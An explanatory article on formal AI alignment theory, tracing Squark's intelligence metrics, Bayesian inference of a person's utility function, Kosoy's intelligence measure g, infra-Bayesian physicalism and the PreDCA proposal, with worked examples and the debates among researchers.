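X is an ideal universe in which the hardware never breaks. Y is the physical universe, which has the plain Solomonoff distribution and need not obey D or even contain the agent. The two are connected only by logic, in that the process that produces Q in X can serve as a model of the processes that build imperfect copies of the agent in Y. If the process in X produces Q, that is a reason to expect similar processes in Y to produce Q too. A program is good if its imperfect copies would bring about high utility. This removes the parameter t, and an agent can find a fault in its hardware without contradicting D, because the fault is a fact about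 Y.

The drawback is that the utility function can no longer rely on D to specify what the world is made of, since Y may be any computable universe. A commenter on *Building Phenomenological Bridges*, a LessWrong post about how an AI could relate its perceptions to a model of the world, had described the same difficulty for UDT agents in general. Such an agent proves theorems about how the world would behave if the agent's program responded to inputs in a certain way. Its goals have to refer to the world at the most basic level, and nobody knows how to define a paperclip at that level.

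Squark proposed a partial solution for an agent that cares about the Game of Life, a cellular automaton. The proposal uses a fixed method for reading any universe as a grid of cells. The original utility function scores the cells that obey the rules of Life, a separate rule scores the rest, perhaps at zero, and the total is the sum of the two scores. This is workable when the goal concerns a known, simple physics, but it requires a new decision about how to value every violation of that physics.

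### Readers' difficulties and a plainer account

A reader whose work Squark had cited put off reading the March post because it looked difficult, and complained of having to memorize "an alphabet's worth of abbreviations". Squark replied that the Legg–Hutter measure can already score every program written for a particular machine, and that the new metric adjusts those scores to account for the program being part of the physical world. Squark added that most of the ideas come from UDT, but that UDT evaluates an algorithm's decisions, whereas the metric evaluates programs for a fixed robot.

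Squark explains the next version, *Agents with Cartesian childhood and Physicalist adulthood*, almost entirely in words and gives the formula at the end. This version corrects another fault. The choice of reference machine can determine which program wins, though Squark had earlier expected it to matter little. Squark imagines a prior that gives very high probability to a universe of "Snarks", creatures that create a great deal of utility when they see a robot whose code is all zeros and eat any other robot. The all-zeros program then gets the highest score without doing anything intelligent.

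The correction divides the robot into two machines. A "child" machine observes the world but has no output channels. It writes a program for an "adult" machine, which receives the program when the human operator chooses. The metric scores the child's code only by the program it writes, so it does not reward code just because the Snarks happen to like it. Squark thought a theorem showing how little the new metric depends on the reference machine would be very valuable, but did not have one.

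One reader asked to see the calculation for a real device, such as a thermostat or a circuit that adds 32-bit numbers. Squark replied that this would be very complicated, because no computer can calculate Solomonoff probabilities and the right definition of logical probability might still be unsettled. A simplified demonstration might be possible with a computable set of universes, and Squark said writing one was worth considering.

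## Inferring a person's utility function from the assumption that they were selected

Squark's metrics score programs by how well they serve a given utility function. The last part of the 2013 post considers the inverse problem. Building a strong AI means finding the best agent for a known utility function, whereas making the AI friendly means finding the utility function of an existing agent, a human whom Squark calls Alice.

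### From Alice to U*

The inference applies Bayes' rule, with Alice as the evidence and her utility function U as the unknown. Squark's prior assumes that a random program computes U, as in the Solomonoff distribution. For each candidate U, Squark assumes that an optimization process of power β selected for intelligence in pursuing U, and reweights the distribution over universes accordingly. The likelihood is the probability, under the reweighted distribution, that the agent is Alice. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood gives a posterior over utility functions. Squark's answer, U*(Alice), assigns each history its average value under the candidates, weighted by their posterior probabilities.

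Squark notes that this average might not converge. A program that is one bit longer gets half the weight, but if it can output values four times as large, the contributions grow and the sum has no limit. Squark therefore restricts utility functions to values between 0 and 1. The metric creates another difficulty because each candidate U has its own self-referential equation, and when that equation has several solutions, Alice's likelihood depends on which one you pick.

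As an illustration that avoids this difficulty, suppose there are two equally likely universes. One always yields Alice and the other always yields a rival. Under U₁, Alice scores 0.9 and the rival 0.1. Under U₂, Alice scores 0.4 and the rival 0.6. Since each universe yields only one program, the scores don't depend on β. Alice's likelihood under U₁ is

e^(0.9β) / (e^(0.9β) + e^(0.1β))

which is 0.982 at β = 5. The same calculation for U₂ gives 0.269. With equal priors, U₁ therefore has a posterior probability of about 0.785. The table also covers the case in which U₁ takes three more bits to write, so that its prior is an eighth of U₂'s.

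| β | Posterior of U₁, equal priors | Posterior of U₁, three bits longer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 0.79 | 0.31 |
| 20 | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| no limit | 1 | 1 |

The average can rank universes differently from the most probable candidate. At β = 5, with U₁ three bits longer, U₂ is more than twice as probable as U₁ and ranks the rival's universe higher. But U* gives Alice's universe 0.56 and the rival's 0.44, because U₁ rates Alice's universe 0.8 higher, while U₂ rates the rival's only 0.2 higher. Restricting utilities to values between 0 and 1 limits their scale but doesn't fix it. In ordinary decision theory, halving a utility function's range doesn't change the preferences it describes. Here, halving the range of U₁ has the same effect on its likelihood as halving β, and it also halves the influence of U₁ on the average.

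### How strong the selection was

Letting β go to infinity, as Squark recommends for measuring intelligence, doesn't work here because humans are not optimal for their own values. In that limit, any utility function that a rival would serve better than Alice would gets a likelihood of zero. If Alice values U₂ but is bad at achieving it, a large β makes the wrong answer nearly certain.

Squark tentatively proposes treating β as another unknown, with a prior that favours simple values. If β is equally likely to be 5 or 20 in the example, and the utility functions have equal priors, U₁'s posterior is 0.87.

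Complicated values pose a harder problem. Because scores lie between 0 and 1, selection can raise Alice's probability by a factor of at most e^β, which is about 1.44β bits of evidence. Suppose her values take 1,000 more bits to write than some irrelevant function, such as the number of stars in a remote galaxy, under which every program scores the same. The evidence from her existence can't outweigh that difference unless β is at least 693. But a β that large leaves little tolerance for human failings, because a rival who was as likely as Alice before selection but scores just 0.01 more becomes about 1,000 times as probable as she is.

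### What else would explain Alice

A utility function could assign 1 to histories that contain Alice's exact program and 0 to all others. Nobody scores higher on this function than she does, and strong selection for it would almost certainly produce her.

The prior protects against this. Suppose it takes 1,000 bits to specify Alice exactly and 400 bits to write a more ordinary utility function, which she and 2²⁵⁰ other equally likely programs serve equally well, with none better. Under strong selection, the ordinary function loses 400 bits in the prior and 250 in the likelihood, and this total of 650 is far less than the 1,000 bits lost by a function that specifies Alice. The prior protects less well against functions that reward only a few of her quirks. If Alice has ten habits that could each as easily have been the opposite, such as putting on her left shoe first, including them in the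 utility function adds about ten bits to its length and can raise her likelihood by nearly ten bits. The inference then has little basis for deciding whether she cares which shoe goes on first.

Another worry is that evolution, the process that actually produced Alice, selected for reproduction and not for what she values. A count of descendants is a short utility function that explains a lot about human beings. One can reply that Squark's process O is hypothetical and selects for Alice's own goals, and that her use of contraception is evidence against the count of descendants. The strength of this evidence again depends on β. Suppose the count is ten bits shorter than her real values. Alice scores 0.7 under her real values and 0.3 under the count, while an equally likely rival who wants as many children as possible scores the reverse. Her real values are then more probable than the count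 only when β exceeds about 17. Anyone who makes this reply also has to accept that the assumption behind the inference is false of humans, because evolution made people good at achieving their own goals only so far as this helped them to reproduce.

The most general objection comes from Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann, who argued in 2018 that behaviour cannot reveal an agent's preferences without assumptions about how the agent is irrational. Someone who reliably gets what they want behaves exactly like someone who wants the opposite and reliably fails. Favouring simple explanations doesn't help, since the second explanation is hardly longer than the first. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* responds to a reader's suggestion that the physical facts about a person might still distinguish the two. It argues that attributing preferences to someone is an interpretation we choose for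 some purpose, not a fact about the world. The interpretation seems natural because humans instinctively interpret one another in much the same way.

Squark's construction rules out the reversed reading by assumption. Under 1 − U₁, Alice would score 0.1 and the rival 0.9, so at β = 5, selecting for 1 − U₁ is about 55 times less likely to yield Alice than selecting for U₁. The assumption seems reasonable for people, but it implies only that Alice tends to be good at getting what she values. If she gambles every weekend, it doesn't determine whether she enjoys gambling or misjudges the odds.

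### The committee and the homeopath

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of AI alignment, defended a similar inversion in an exchange of comments with Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher. Kosoy expected to have a rigorous intelligence metric I(A, U) soon, and proposed using it to find the utility function U for which a given agent A counts as highly intelligent. People who notice a bias in their own behaviour usually think "it was stupid of me to do X" rather than "I don't know what I want". Kosoy took this as a sign that behaviour can be divided into rational and irrational parts.

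Christiano doubted that maximizing I(A, U) would find a satisfactory U and asked what it would do with a committee. The right answer for a committee seems to be the outcome of some bargaining process among its members, and it is unclear why looking for the preferences the committee satisfies most effectively would find that outcome.

Kosoy replied that if the members cooperate efficiently, so that no alternative would be better for one and no worse for the others, then their joint policy maximizes some weighted average of their utility functions. Suppose Ann and Bob can choose among three outcomes. The first is worth 10 to Ann and 0 to Bob, the second 7 to Ann and 6 to Bob, and the third 0 to Ann and 9 to Bob. If they choose the second, any average that gives Ann a weight between 0.30 and 0.67 explains the choice. More complicated choices narrow the range, and Kosoy would take a point inside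 it, such as the centre.

Kosoy conceded that this might not reproduce the bargain the members would strike if they had more options. Suppose a superintelligence can also offer Ann and Bob 10 each, or Ann 0 and Bob 20. The Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the two gains, picks 7 for Ann and 6 for Bob from the original options, and 10 each from the enlarged set. But the centre of the range gives Ann a weight of 0.48, so the weighted average is highest when Bob gets 20 and Ann gets nothing.

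Christiano's main complaint was that real committees have not reached an efficient compromise, and that assuming they have "is dodging the difficulty". Christiano preferred to predict what people would conclude after very long deliberation and use that. Kosoy answered that the right kind of inference would recover the results of deliberation without the need to specify its conditions.

An agent is 90% sure that homeopathy works better than conventional medicine. It sees a controlled trial that supports conventional medicine and must choose a pill. Sometimes it has no time to think, doesn't see why the trial is relevant, and takes the homeopathic pill. At other times it works out that the trial shows which medicine works better, and takes the conventional pill. Kosoy models the agent's ignorance of this connection as uncertainty about logic. Outcomes in which the trial is wrong are then logically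 impossible, though the agent doesn't know this. When the agent chooses without thinking, it mostly expects these impossible outcomes, so those choices have little influence on the inferred utility of the possible ones. Even if the agent has time to think in only one case out of ten, the inferred utility function ranks the conventional pill higher.

This accounts for error better than a single number β does, because it distinguishes mistaken beliefs from values. But it requires inferring the agent's logical beliefs together with its utility function, and Kosoy admitted that fitting both at once risks overfitting. This is the same problem Armstrong and Mindermann raised. Kosoy had no complete answer, but thought it natural for an outside observer to attribute human values to humans, and expected the correct formalism to reflect that.

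Kosoy and Christiano also disagreed about whether anyone could build this. Kosoy imagined training an inference algorithm on artificial agents with randomly chosen utility functions and then applying it to a human. Christiano objected that the human case would be far too complex to compute and very different from the training examples. He considered the approach "at best plan B".

### Kosoy's measure g

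Kosoy later defined a measure of intelligence, g, that depends on the utility function and discounts contrived ones. A policy has intelligence of at least g, relative to a utility function U and some beliefs about the world, if every policy π′ that does at least as well satisfies

K(π′) ≥ K(U) + D + g

where K is length in bits and D measures how far the beliefs depart from the Solomonoff distribution. If U takes 100 bits, the beliefs cost 50, and the shortest policy that does as well takes 400, then g is 250. The utility function that rewards doing whatever Alice does is about as long as Alice's policy, so it gives a g of roughly zero.

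A reader objected that no policy should be much more complex than its reward function, because any policy can be rewritten as a reward for following it. Kosoy answered that this holds only for that contrived reward, and that other reward functions can be far simpler than the policies that serve them. Still, "whatever is best for U" seems to be a short description of a very good policy. Kosoy's first solution to this puzzle was to count computing time and memory as well as program length. The rules of chess fit on a page, but playing well takes either an enormous search or a very long list of moves. Kosoy then noticed that length alone is enough if the agent's beliefs resemble the Solomonoff distribution, because the best policy is then uncomputable and has no finite program. Changing the reference machine changes g by at most a fixed number of bits. By contrast, for some reference machines,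 the agent with the highest Legg–Hutter score repeats one action forever because it expects any other to lead to an inescapable hell.

A high g does not by itself determine U. Kosoy conjectured that if two utility functions both give a policy a sufficiently high g, acting optimally for one is nearly optimal for the other, but later thought the formal statement was false. A reply in the discussion of *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda Status 2023* also withdraws a conjecture about utility functions, because an agent's policy remains just as optimal if the utility is set to zero after an action the agent never takes.

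The physicalist version of g, which Kosoy developed with Alexander Appel, compares a program with policies drawn from a baseline distribution. It amounts to

g = −log₂(probability that a policy drawn from the baseline does at least as well)

so if one policy in a million does as well, g is about 20. For comparison, β describes the process that made the agent, and one must supply it before the inference can start. The calculation of g needs no assumption about where the agent came from.

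The earlier example shows how g relates to the evidence from selection. Let the baseline give Alice and the rival a probability of ½ each. Under U₁, the rival does worse than Alice, so g is 1 bit. As β grows, selection for U₁ raises her probability from ½ towards 1, so the evidence for U₁ also approaches 1 bit. Under U₂, both programs do at least as well as Alice, so g is 0. But the evidence against U₂ is 0.9 bits at β = 5 and 4.8 bits at β = 20, and it keeps growing with β. Inference with g therefore never excludes a utility function just because somebody else would serve it better, which makes g more suitable for humans. Kosoy suspects that the utility function becomes somewhat ambiguous when g is finite, as it must be for humans, and suggests resolving the ambiguity arbitrarily or by some cautious rule.

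### Finding the people who made the AI

Applying g to a real person first requires finding that person in a physical universe. *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* proposes a theory of agents that do this. An infra-Bayesian agent holds a set of probability distributions instead of a single one and judges each policy by its worst expected result across the set. Its hypotheses describe the universe from the outside, combining beliefs about physics with beliefs about what various programs would output. Like Squark, Kosoy and Appel want an agent to be able to learn from its own existence, for instance by giving the theory of evolution more credence because it explains the agent's origin.

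The bridge transform is a mathematical operation that determines which programs a universe runs. In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy gives her interviewer, Filan, the example of an agent that wants to know whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room. The agent supposes first that its program would respond to a red room by raising its left hand, then that it would raise its right. If the physical world would look different in the two cases, the program is running somewhere in that universe with a red room as its input. Utility also depends only on which programs run and what they output, so a simulated tree is worth as much as a physical one.

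Kosoy's alignment proposal, PreDCA ("precursor detection, classification and assistance"), combines the bridge transform with g. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda Status 2023* renames it "Physicalist Superimitation". Under each hypothesis about the universe, the AI looks for its precursors, which are agents that could have prevented the AI's program from ever running, such as a programmer who could have refused to write it. If some precursor is clearly not a human, an animal or an earlier AI, the AI discards the hypothesis, because the hypothesis probably describes a simulation set up to manipulate the AI. Otherwise the AI identifies the humans among the precursors, infers their utility functions, and acts on a combination of those functions. The AI would gain nothing by altering people's values, because only the unaltered people are precursors.

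One critic on LessWrong argued that the bridge transform does not detect which programs are running. In the critic's example, one program searches for a proof that a formal system is contradictory, and another searches for a model showing that it is consistent. If either succeeds, the other must fail, so a universe that runs only the first program also looks different depending on the output of the second. The critic then imagined that the first program simulates a person who gets an electric shock if a contradiction is found, and asked whether running the second program would count as running the person. Kosoy replied that a person involves many other computations (everything they would do throughout the episode), and that a universe that runs only the second program contains no trace of these.

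The critic also doubted that any procedure could filter out every hypothesis designed to deceive the AI. Kosoy pointed to cryptographic protocols that resist all attacks under stated assumptions, despite the vast number of possible attacks, and hoped to prove a similar theorem. The critic further argued that PreDCA would extract values from "extremely messy patterns and behaviors" and might not separate what people care about from the quirks of their civilization. This criticism resembles the problem of Alice's left shoe, and Kosoy's reply did not address it in detail.

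### Preferring that something not happen

In the original theory, an agent can never prefer that a program not run. The bridge transform can show that a program is running but never that it isn't, because a finer description of physics might reveal the program running at a smaller scale. An agent that judges by the worst case must therefore assume that any program it dislikes is running, whatever it does. Kosoy and Appel call this restriction on preferences the monotonicity principle. It implies that a selfish agent regards death as the worst possible outcome and never objects to extra copies of itself.

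Humans don't have such preferences. Alice presumably wants fewer people to be in agony, but the theory could not attribute that wish to her. Kosoy later called this the strongest objection to the formalism.

Ogren's post *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (April 2025) removes the restriction, using mathematics it credits to Kosoy. The new "conservative" bridge transform starts only from possibilities in which the universe settles as few computations as the hypothesis allows. A hypothesis can then imply that a program is not running, and an agent can prefer that the program not run.

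Kosoy and Appel had mentioned a similar change as an easy way around the restriction, but pointed out that it breaks the rule that a more informative hypothesis should give a more informative result. They expected this to interfere with learning. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* confirms with a small example that the rule fails. Given complete ignorance about how computation and physics are related, the conservative transform gives the confident result that they are unrelated. Given a more specific hypothesis, it can instead give the result that the universe settles every computation, which the first result had ruled out. It is still unknown whether agents of this kind can learn. The post calls the lack of a learning theory the biggest remaining gap, and says that any proof that such an agent is safe would depend on having one.
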